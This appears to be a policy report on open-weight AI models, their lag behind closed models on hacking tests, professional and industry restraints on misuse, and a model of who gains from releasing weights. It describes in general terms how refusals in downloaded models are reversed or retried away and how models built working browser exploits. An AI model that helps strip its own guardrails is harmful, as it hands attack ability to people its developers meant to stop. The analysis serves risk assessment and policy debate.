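# Widely available AI: who gains, and whether culture can replace law in restraining misuse

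## What is the argument, and how open is access to AI now?

Misuse of AI is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, for instance to break into a company's network or plan a poisoning. Before AI, many such acts required years of training or a large organisation, so few people could carry them out, and most of those few answered to a profession or an employer. Companies now sell AI systems to almost anyone with an internet connection, and some publish models that anyone can download. Some people argue that this access removes the old restraints, and that how people use AI will depend mainly on their culture.

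In this report, a norm is a shared rule of conduct enforced by conscience, reputation or exclusion rather than by the state. The culture of the people who hold a tool means the norms they share and their readiness to enforce them. Law means the rules the state makes and enforces, including liability, licensing and regulation as well as criminal law. Some restraints fall between the two, such as industry norms, under which the companies in a trade refrain from something that no statute forbids.

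### Skill and ability

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, stated the argument concisely in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 essay for *The Guardian*. He was responding to a joint warning from the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) about AI models that can break into networks on their own.

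Schneier writes that for most of history, people had to learn a skill before they could use it, but computers separated skill from ability. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. There may have been some bravado in that claim, but they knew how networks worked. "Script kiddies" lacked that knowledge and ran attack tools that other people had written. As the tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier thinks AI is now widening the gap between skill and ability much faster, and well beyond computing, because a model can advise on almost any kind of harm.

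Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Serious harm once needed skill. Any doctor knows how to poison someone without trace, and any bridge engineer knows where to put the explosives, but few other people do.
2. Acquiring the skill brought people under a profession's rules. Murderous doctors are rare, on this account, because the long training also instils a moral code.
3. AI supplies the ability without the skill. People who have only the ability are often outsiders with no professional community around them.
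4. Guardrails (the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to limit harmful use) will not hold once capable models run on private machines.
5. So restraint falls to the user's own norms.

Schneier argues for each step up to the failure of guardrails, but he does not go on to infer that restraint depends on users' own norms. He proposes that defenders use the same models to find flaws earlier, write better software, spot unusual behaviour and respond faster, and that they do the equivalent for every other risk that AI heightens. These measures aim to build resilience, the ability of targets and of society to withstand and recover from attacks, whoever makes them. Someone could accept all of Schneier's premises and conclude that hospitals and banks should harden their systems without having any view about culture.

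Schneier's case against guardrails addresses three proposals. First, companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people will share downloadable models that do not refuse. Second, companies can have their models report malicious users to the authorities, but a model running on someone's own computer will not report anyone, so this gains "a few months at best". Third, developers could build models that lack the dangerous knowledge. This safeguard would survive downloading if it worked, but Schneier thinks it cannot, because nobody can teach a doctor to treat poisonings without teaching how poisons act, and a model that can find software flaws to fix them can also find them for an attacker. Whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more is a separate question, which the literature calls the offence–defence balance.

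Two of the premises are less certain than they look. The claim that training instils restraint is an empirical one about professions, and Schneier offers no data for it. The claim that AI supplies ability depends on uplift, the extra capability a person gains from AI over what they could do without it. Someone who could have found the same poisoning advice in a library gains little from a model that repeats it. Schneier also says that today's models all do better in the hands of skilled attackers, so for now ability is largely, but not completely, separate from skill.

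### What else restrains people

The inference to norms looks weaker beside an older account of what governs behaviour. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig described four constraints: law, norms, markets and architecture. Law constrains people through the threat of punishment, norms through the disapproval of others, and markets through price. Architecture, the way the physical or technical world is built, makes some acts easy and others hard or impossible. A locked door, for example, can stop a thief who fears neither the police nor his neighbours. In computing, much of the architecture is software. The four constraints interact, and the state can use law to change the other three, as when it taxes cigarettes or requires car manufacturers to fit seat belts.

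Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network with the help of an AI model faces several obstacles. They risk prison, friends or fellow hackers might despise an attack on a hospital, and the computing costs money. The model's guardrails and the hospital's own security, both forms of architecture, also stand in the way. Downloading a model removes only the guardrails. Hacking is still a crime, the hospital's defences are unchanged, and the attacker still has to pay for the computing.

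So Schneier's premises alone don't establish that restraint falls to norms. For that conclusion to follow, the law must also do little to restrain these users, the price must be low, and the targets must stay weak. People have measured the price and the speed at which capabilities move from guarded services to models that anyone can download.

### Open-weight and closed models

How an AI model behaves depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, where it can monitor what they do and close their accounts. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models work this way. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

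People often call such models "open source", as Schneier does, but strictly the term requires more than releasing the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The difference hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run a model and change it.

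They are also enough to undo most guardrails. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which explains why. Monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access, which a developer gives up on release. The model's trained habit of refusing remains, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily. When one open-weight model refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times. The developer also can't recall the model, because copies are already on other people's machines.

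AISI also lists the benefits of open weights. Users can run a model without sending data to its maker, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it staying the same. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. These are good reasons to publish a model, and part of why developers keep releasing capable ones.

Schneier is right that guardrails do not constrain a determined person with a downloaded model. He also assumes that the downloaded models are capable, which is a matter of degree.

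### How far the open models trail

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before everyone else can exploit them. Some developers try to use this time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its strongest model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If enough companies do this, staged release will become an industry norm.

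AISI's estimate of the buffer rests on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form) and attacks on websites. Eighteen suit a technically minded non-expert, and eight call for ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The other is the cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. The range AISI describes most fully, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI then matched each open model with the closed model that had done about as well, and counted the months between their release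 dates.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI's figure of a 4 to 7 month lag comes from these two comparisons. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks, and because when an attack stalls, it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. The simulated networks had no defenders. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so its results may slightly understate their ability. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 separately and also put its hacking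 ability level with Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026).

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the cheapest but did not get as far on The Last Ones. These prices are for a developer's hosted service. Anyone who wants to avoid monitoring by a company has to find the hardware, which may cost more or less. Still, sums of this size will not deter many people, so Lessig's market constraint looks weak here.

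Two later measurements seem at first to disagree with AISI's and with each other. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162), while Mythos Preview scored 165 and the leading closed models of October scored 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

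The estimates differ partly because AISI and Epoch AI tested hacking, while Raschka used an index of general capability. They also count the lag between different dates. AISI counted from one model's release to another's. Epoch AI counted back from October, although GLM-5.3 had been out since August, and a lag counted that way grows every day until a better open model arrives. Counted to its release, GLM-5.3 trailed by four or five months, which is well inside AISI's range. In Raschka's figures, similarly, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later.

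It is less clear that the gap is closing. AISI saw it narrow for hacking. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka's figures for the lag at launch show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro that November and 175 for Ergo in December. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on tests whose contents are private. One likely explanation is that developers can train towards a test they can see, in which case the public scores understate the gap. All of these measurements also use only closed models that people outside the companies could test, and the companies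 may have reached the same level earlier in private.

### Are small open models "just as good"?

Schneier writes in his essay that smaller, cheaper open-source models, some of which run on people's own computers, are "just as good" as the frontier models. This was wrong about hacking in July 2026. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, the day Schneier posted the essay on his blog. In its full report, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American ones. Two weeks later, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

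The claim looked stronger by the end of the summer. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models. That is only one test, and on Epoch AI's broader index GLM-5.3 was still 11 points behind the leaders in October. But it had nearly caught up with the closed models of the spring. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compare it with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, since both can build a complete working attack without human help. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, though Epoch AI's scores also support the claim.

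Open models are not necessarily small. Two of the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 with 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion, are too large to run on an ordinary home computer (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Small models are catching up, though. Willison (2026) reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, came within one point of GLM-5.2 on a general index. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Neither finding is about hacking. Schneier also thinks groups of small models working together are especially strong, but scores for single models cannot confirm or refute this.

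I doubt his argument needs parity, however.

A model can be well behind the frontier and still do damage. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model identified the flaws behind the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Opening a malicious web page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on a Firefox user's computer.

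Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, objects that an exploit is only one step, because the attacker still has to set up the page and bring victims to it. This is a fair reason to expect less harm than the laboratory result suggests. But setting up a web page takes far less skill than finding a flaw in a browser, so the ability to do harm still depends less on training than it once did.

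Closed models have meanwhile kept improving. No model had completed The Last Ones until April 2026. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a much better secured network in every completed run, although its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI had cautioned in July that the lag it measured could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in the spring. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating them within about four months. If the next open-weight models stay within AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, then in the first half of 2027 anyone with the hardware will be able to run a model that matches the two OpenAI models.

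## What held misuse back before, and has it weakened?

Schneier attributes the rarity of murderous doctors and terrorist engineers to their long training. Other explanations also fit, and each implies a different outcome when AI replaces that training.

The rarity of murder by doctors does not alone show that medical training restrains them, since most people without that training never murder anyone either. Showing restraint would require evidence that doctors murder less often than similar people who never studied medicine. Murders by doctors are also easy to miss. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed patients for more than twenty years before the police arrested him in 1998, and a public inquiry later counted 215 victims.

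### Four explanations

If Schneier is right, training instils a moral code along with the ability to do harm, and AI spreads the ability without the code. This explanation allows culture the largest role, because if medical schools can instil a code, perhaps other institutions could instil one in people who use AI.

Selection could produce the same result without any ethical teaching. A commenter on Schneier's post, who signs as Winter, pointed out that a would-be murderer who chose medicine would have to study for over a decade while hiding their impulses from teachers, who tend to fail students they consider dangerous. Winter's example is a Rotterdam medical student whose teachers held back his diploma because they thought him unfit, and who went on to kill neighbours and a professor. The medical school kept him out of the profession, but he used a gun and needed no medical knowledge. If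 selection explains the restraint, AI gives specialist abilities to people whom long training used to deter or screen out, and ethics lessons would not restore that screening.

A qualified doctor also has a career to lose. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), the American legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma writes that a profession requires its members to hold a licence, complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical rules. Those who fall below the standard risk their livelihood. If this risk is what restrains trained people, they will be about as careful with AI as they were before, at least where someone could trace the harm to them. The new danger would come from users who have little to lose. The state usually backs professional licences, so this restraint never depended on norms alone.

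Supervision by colleagues also held misuse back. A hospital doctor who wants an unusual drug has to get it from a pharmacist, and a nurse may ask what it is for. Shipman committed most of his murders after he left a group practice to work alone. If colleagues are the main restraint, AI weakens it even for trained people, because a skilled person with a capable model needs fewer helpers. A developer that monitors a closed model takes over part of the colleagues' role, but it can't continue once it publishes the weights.

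All four explanations may be partly true, but they differ on whether training by itself lowers the rate of harm, and on what trained people do when they have less to lose or nobody is watching. There is some evidence on both points.

### Engineers in violent groups

Terrorist engineers are rare, as Schneier says, but they are more common than terrorists with most other degrees. In *Engineers of jihad*, the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that a disproportionate share of Islamist radicals had an engineering background.

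In earlier work, the two had listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, from 30 nationalities. They established the education level of 284, of whom 196 had been to university. They knew what 178 of these had studied, and 78 (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the countries they came from. Even if nobody with a missing record was an engineer, engineers made up 19% of the whole list, compared with roughly 3.5% of working men. A second list of 265 extremists in Western countries had far fewer graduates, but 59% of the 22 whose subject they knew were engineers.

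Gambetta and Hertog found no sign that the groups took in engineers because they wanted people who could build bombs. Most attacks used simple technology, a few specialists made the bombs, and many engineers in the Palestinian movement Hamas held management jobs. Chance friendships in engineering faculties could explain the engineers in one group, but not in several that had grown up independently. The researchers concluded that two causes worked together: a mindset that draws some people both to engineering and to ideologies of strict order, and the frustration of ambitious graduates who could not find the work they had been led to expect.

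Their evidence for this mindset comes mainly from American surveys. In 1984, 46% of male academics in engineering described themselves as both conservative and religious, the highest share in any field. An older survey found that engineering also ranked highest among students, including those in their first semesters. The mindset was therefore present before the training could have produced it, which points to selection. So selection into a demanding course can weaken restraint as well as strengthen it.

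The evidence on ambition comes from Saudi Arabia, where Saudi engineers could easily find good jobs. Of the nine Saudis on the list whose field of study was known, only one was an engineer. A separate sample of Saudi militants had one engineer among eleven. These numbers are tiny, but they are what one would expect if having a career to lose keeps people out of violent groups.

These figures are a limited test of Schneier's claim. They compare engineers mostly with other graduates, and education records were missing for 120 of the 404. Few of the attacks drew on engineering skill, so the figures are better evidence on whether training makes people less violent in general than on whether it stops them from abusing what they learned. The political cause also seems to matter a good deal, since engineers were almost absent from left-wing groups in Europe and Latin America, where law and humanities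 students were prominent. Among 93 non-Islamist Palestinian militants whose degrees the researchers could identify, doctors were the largest single group, with 16, so whatever code they had learned in medical school did not keep them from joining.

### Scientists who used their training

The Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo drew on professional skill for its March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, in which members released the nerve agent sarin and killed at least 13 people. A trained chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had led the work on the sarin, and the five men who carried it onto the trains included a heart surgeon and three physics graduates. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, needed willing specialists because he had no scientific training. Supervision by colleagues did not prevent the attack because the colleagues inside the cult shared the plan.

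Aum also tried for years to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and apparently harmed nobody with them, although the man in charge had graduate training in biology. Part of what held misuse back, then, was technical difficulty rather than conscience, and a model that could have corrected the cult's mistakes would have removed that obstacle.

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, Ivins's training, career and colleagues did not keep him from carrying out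 the attacks.

Two cases are too few to estimate a rate of misuse, and thousands of chemists and microbiologists with similar skills have harmed nobody. But both cases are evidence against the idea that training reliably instils restraint. They also make it hard to say that AI is removing a barrier that used to work well.

### When a profession lowers restraint

People can also learn bad norms at work. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested this on bank employees. According to the University of Zurich summary, the researchers recruited 128 people from a large international bank and 80 from other banks, and randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. One group answered questions about their work, such as how long they had been in banking, and the other answered questions about their leisure. Everyone then tossed a coin in private,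 reported the results, and could earn up to $200 by lying. The researchers could not tell who had lied, but they could compare each group's reported winnings with what chance would produce.

The bankers who had been thinking about their leisure time were honest on average, while those who had been thinking about their work were significantly less honest. In a very similar test of 133 employees from other industries, reminding them of their jobs did not make them less honest.

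In Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal distinguishes between a culture that makes bankers dishonest and an industry that attracts dishonest people. Random assignment put the same sort of people in both groups, so selection cannot explain the difference between them. It seems the same person can be more or less honest depending on which norms come to mind.

The finding is not settled. The researchers did not draw a random sample of the banking industry, and they warned against applying the result to all of it. Lying about a coin toss for money is also very different from poisoning someone. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a professional culture always adds restraint. Someone who uses AI without joining a profession may never absorb its norms, which may discourage misconduct in some trades and encourage it in others. The researchers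 mention a proposal that bankers swear an oath like the Hippocratic Oath, and note that nobody had yet tested whether this would work.

### Does AI weaken the professions from inside?

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), two law professors at Boston University, go beyond the question of people bypassing the professions and argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages the institutions themselves. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education. People learn these norms, and police one another's conduct, inside organisations such as hospitals and universities.

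Hartzog and Silbey think AI harms this process in three ways. When staff hand tasks to AI, they lose skill, and experienced employees no longer pass their know-how to their successors. Software makes choices that people used to argue about, using rules nobody can see or contest. People who work with machines instead of colleagues get less practice in handling disagreement.

The loss of people who can object is the change most directly relevant to misuse. Hartzog and Silbey recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, which was a false alarm. They argue that an AI system risks nothing and has no reason to challenge its superiors. If they are right, the leader of a group like Aum, who once needed a team of specialists, any of whom might have gone to the police, could manage with one or two. With a closed model, refusals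 and monitoring partly replace those objectors, but a downloaded model offers much less protection.

Beyond this point, the essay supports Schneier's argument less than its title suggests. As Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* notes, Hartzog and Silbey think that in most cases the damage comes from AI working exactly as intended, so misuse is not their subject. Their evidence is also mostly about attitudes and skills. In one survey they cite, 42% of workers who had received useless AI-generated work from a colleague came to see that colleague as less trustworthy. They offer no evidence that misconduct increased in offices or hospitals that adopted AI, which would be needed to show that restraint had weakened.

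Their critics add that the institutions were already in trouble. Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, questions the baseline Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with, because they describe how institutions should work rather than how they do. Paul Horwitz, who discusses Perlman's reply in his April 2026 Jotwell review of the essay, is more sympathetic to Hartzog and Silbey. But he also thinks respect for roles and hierarchies was declining well before AI, and he compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire.

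If Hartzog and Silbey are still right that AI wears away shared norms, culture would be a poor candidate to replace law. They want rules to limit AI's spread.

### Developers as the new gatekeepers

Companies that build AI now do some of the gatekeeping that professions used to do. They decide who may use a model and for what. Most publish a usage policy that lists what customers may not do, and some also hold models back or release them in stages. Where no law requires these measures, they are industry norms.

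AI engineering is not a profession in the way medicine is. Sharma wants to make it one, with licences for engineers who build commercial AI products and a duty to the public that could outweigh an employer's wishes. Such a duty might help engineers who object to a careless release. But these rules would cover only the people who build models, so someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals would not need a licence to run it.

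Staged release goes back to GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, then the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By current standards the model was tiny and the fears look exaggerated, but the episode already showed how a norm of staged release can fail.

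In August 2019 two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-sized version of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Another student, Connor Leahy, had also tried to reproduce the model but decided not to publish his copy after talking to OpenAI and others, though the public could still download Gokaslan and Cohen's version.

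A norm against releasing dangerous models can fail even if nine companies in ten respect it. Suppose that several developers can each build a dangerous model, and that each has a 90% chance of withholding it from the public. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them withhold it is 59% with five developers and 35% with ten. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent and the actual chances may differ.

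Usage policies have a similar weakness, because each covers only one company's customers. Someone banned by one developer can switch to another or download a model. Refusals can also lead honest users to switch. Axios reports that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated with the open-weight GLM-5.2 because leading American models had refused to help.

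### How far the norm held for GLM-5.3

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is a better test than GPT-2, because the model was clearly dangerous and the company makes a point of publishing weights. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. During that time, it gave selected security partners tiered access in controlled environments. It also offered maintainers of open-source projects a bug scan by a GLM model. By then, Axios reports, Z.ai was claiming that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

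The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the gains over GLM-5.2 reported in the model card, the developer's own description. The model improved most at turning flaws into working attacks, the part of the work most useful to an attacker. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests this, more than doubled from 24.4 to 54.4, though the leading closed models still did better. Its CyberGym score for finding flaws rose by only about seven points.

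The norm partly held. A company with a commercial interest in openness accepted that a model could be too dangerous to publish on the day it was ready, and it gave defenders access first. Anthropic had set this precedent in April with Mythos Preview, so the practice had spread to a competitor in another country.

The effect of the delay is less certain. Two weeks is long enough to fix some of the flaws that partners find, but many organisations take longer than that to install a fix. The added safety controls could protect people only until users modified the model, which Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control. The restraint also applied only to the release, not to the model's training. According to the model card, the hacking ability had grown faster than expected, but Axios reports that Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise.

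Anthropic's restraint also lost some of its value once anyone could download a model that came close to Mythos Preview. Withholding Mythos Preview had given defenders a little over four months. That time was useful, but its length depended on Z.ai's progress and its decision to release its model. Cornelißen describes one remaining obstacle, a "brutal" hardware requirement of at least 217 gigabytes. Falling prices and better small models will probably lower it, whatever the developers decide.

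### A promise to pause, and a pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the most explicit promise of restraint. It set out levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, which it describes as a voluntary framework, and dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

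*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, identifies Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world much safer. This argument has some force, and the same reasoning implies that one release is enough to defeat everyone else's caution. But any developer can use the argument, and if they all do, none of them will hold back.

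People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, argues that the promise was never as firm as it looked, since the policy had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the company has basically given up on hard barriers to release and will now rely on arguments it finds reasonable, though he credits it for saying so openly. Both readings could be correct. A promise that lapses when competitors do not match it can still influence them while it lasts, but it is weakest when competition is fierce and the public needs it most.

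Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also delaying the training of its latest model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So a company may hold back without a standing promise to do so, but competitors and governments cannot plan around a decision that the company is free to reverse.

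Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. That is true of a closed model, but the risk to the public also depends on the least careful developer whose model is capable enough to help with such an attack. If developers of open-weight models carry on while Anthropic waits, they will catch up, and defenders who rely on the best closed models will lose some of their lead unless Anthropic lets them use the models it is holding back.

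## Who would gain from open access in theory?

If Anthropic withholds a model and Z.ai publishes one that is nearly as good, anyone able to run Z.ai's model loses little. Withholding a model delays only the people who have no other way to get the same capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses this observation to analyze mathematically who gains most when a developer publishes a model's weights.

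### How long each group would wait

Commey divides the people who might use a withheld model into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, wait for a foreign release, or use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's.
- Opportunists are attackers with few resources who use whatever is easy to get. Their number grows as access becomes cheaper.
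- Scattered defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that would use the model to protect their systems. They often lack the adversaries' other routes.

Each group finds a substitute at an average rate λ. At a rate of 0.70 a year, the average wait is 1/0.70, or about 1.4 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. Commey also assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the coming month stays the same however long it has waited. The probability that it still has no substitute after t years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

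Let q be the useful capability that the model gives a group. If the developer publishes the weights, the group has all of q at once. If the developer withholds them, the group has q after t years only if it has found a substitute by then, and the probability of that is 1 − e^(−λt). On average, publishing therefore adds

q − q × (1 − e^(−λt)) = q × e^(−λt)

The longer a group would otherwise have waited, the more it gains from release. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the gains are:

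| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Gain from release after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.39q | 0.06q |
| Scattered defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.50q | 0.12q |
| Opportunists with no other route | about 0 | no limit | nearly q | nearly q |

Opportunists gain the most from open release, followed by defenders and then sophisticated adversaries. Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries because more of the adversaries would have found an equally good substitute anyway. After three years, most members of both groups would have had a substitute without the release, so nearly all of its remaining effect is on opportunists. They are also the people Schneier worries about, who gain the ability to do harm without having the skill.

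The model may not be equally useful for attack and defence. With these rates, defenders still gain more after one year unless the model is at least 1.28 times as useful to sophisticated adversaries as to defenders. In Commey's baseline, the model is slightly more useful to those adversaries (1.10 against 0.95), but defenders gain more (0.47 against 0.43).

### Why this does not settle whether to release

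The formula measures who gains more capability, but a decision about release also depends on how they use it. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much harm in sophisticated adversaries' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands. In the one-year example, the defenders' extra gain is then 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11. Opportunists gain nearly 1, so release reduces harm only if a unit of capability does less than about 11% as much harm in their hands as in sophisticated adversaries' hands. This calculation leaves out ordinary benefits of openness, such as privacy and competition, and the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights. The result depends heavily on how much harm opportunists would do, which nobody has measured.

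At other rates, adversaries can gain more than defenders. If defenders find substitutes at 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model, so they still gain slightly more from release (0.68 against 0.61).

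To compare whole policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time, counts later years for less, and includes a one-time cost for releasing something that nobody can take back. He ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Each of the four policies came out best somewhere:

| Policy | Where it tends to be best | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | Severe opportunistic misuse, and adversaries who are slow to find substitutes | 18.3% |
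| Selected defenders first, public release later | Fairly high misuse, but large benefits from wide defensive use | 31.3% |
| Open weights with guardrails | Moderate misuse | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Very low misuse | 6.8% |

Guardrails can reduce misuse of a model even when users can remove them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always remove them, but that many casual users don't bother. In his baseline, removable guardrails prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Schneier's objection that guardrails fail on private machines applies more strongly to determined users than to these casual ones.

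The percentages in the table depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the ranges, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with guardrailed open weights at 33.4%. When he narrowed them, the share for controlled access fell to 7.7%. The analysis is therefore not a sound basis for recommending a policy until someone measures the inputs.

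A head start for selected defenders helps only if they have protection in place before the weights are released and before an adversary finds a substitute. At Commey's baseline rates, a typical selected defender has about a 70% chance of doing this with a one-year head start and about a 9% chance with a two-week one, like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3.

### What would break the analysis

Commey stresses that the rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are illustrations. We can't get the real rates from AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, because it measures the time between the releases of two models. A criminal group or a small hospital may take much longer than that to get a model running and put it to use.

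Commey also assumes that each group searches for substitutes independently, which is false whenever a rival publishes its weights. GLM-5.3 gave a substitute to everyone with suitable hardware on the same day. A release like that also gives opportunists another route, which Commey assumes they lack. If they found substitutes as fast as defenders do, another developer's decision to publish would add only 0.50q to them after a year, instead of nearly q. The case for withholding one model therefore weakens with each comparable model that others publish.

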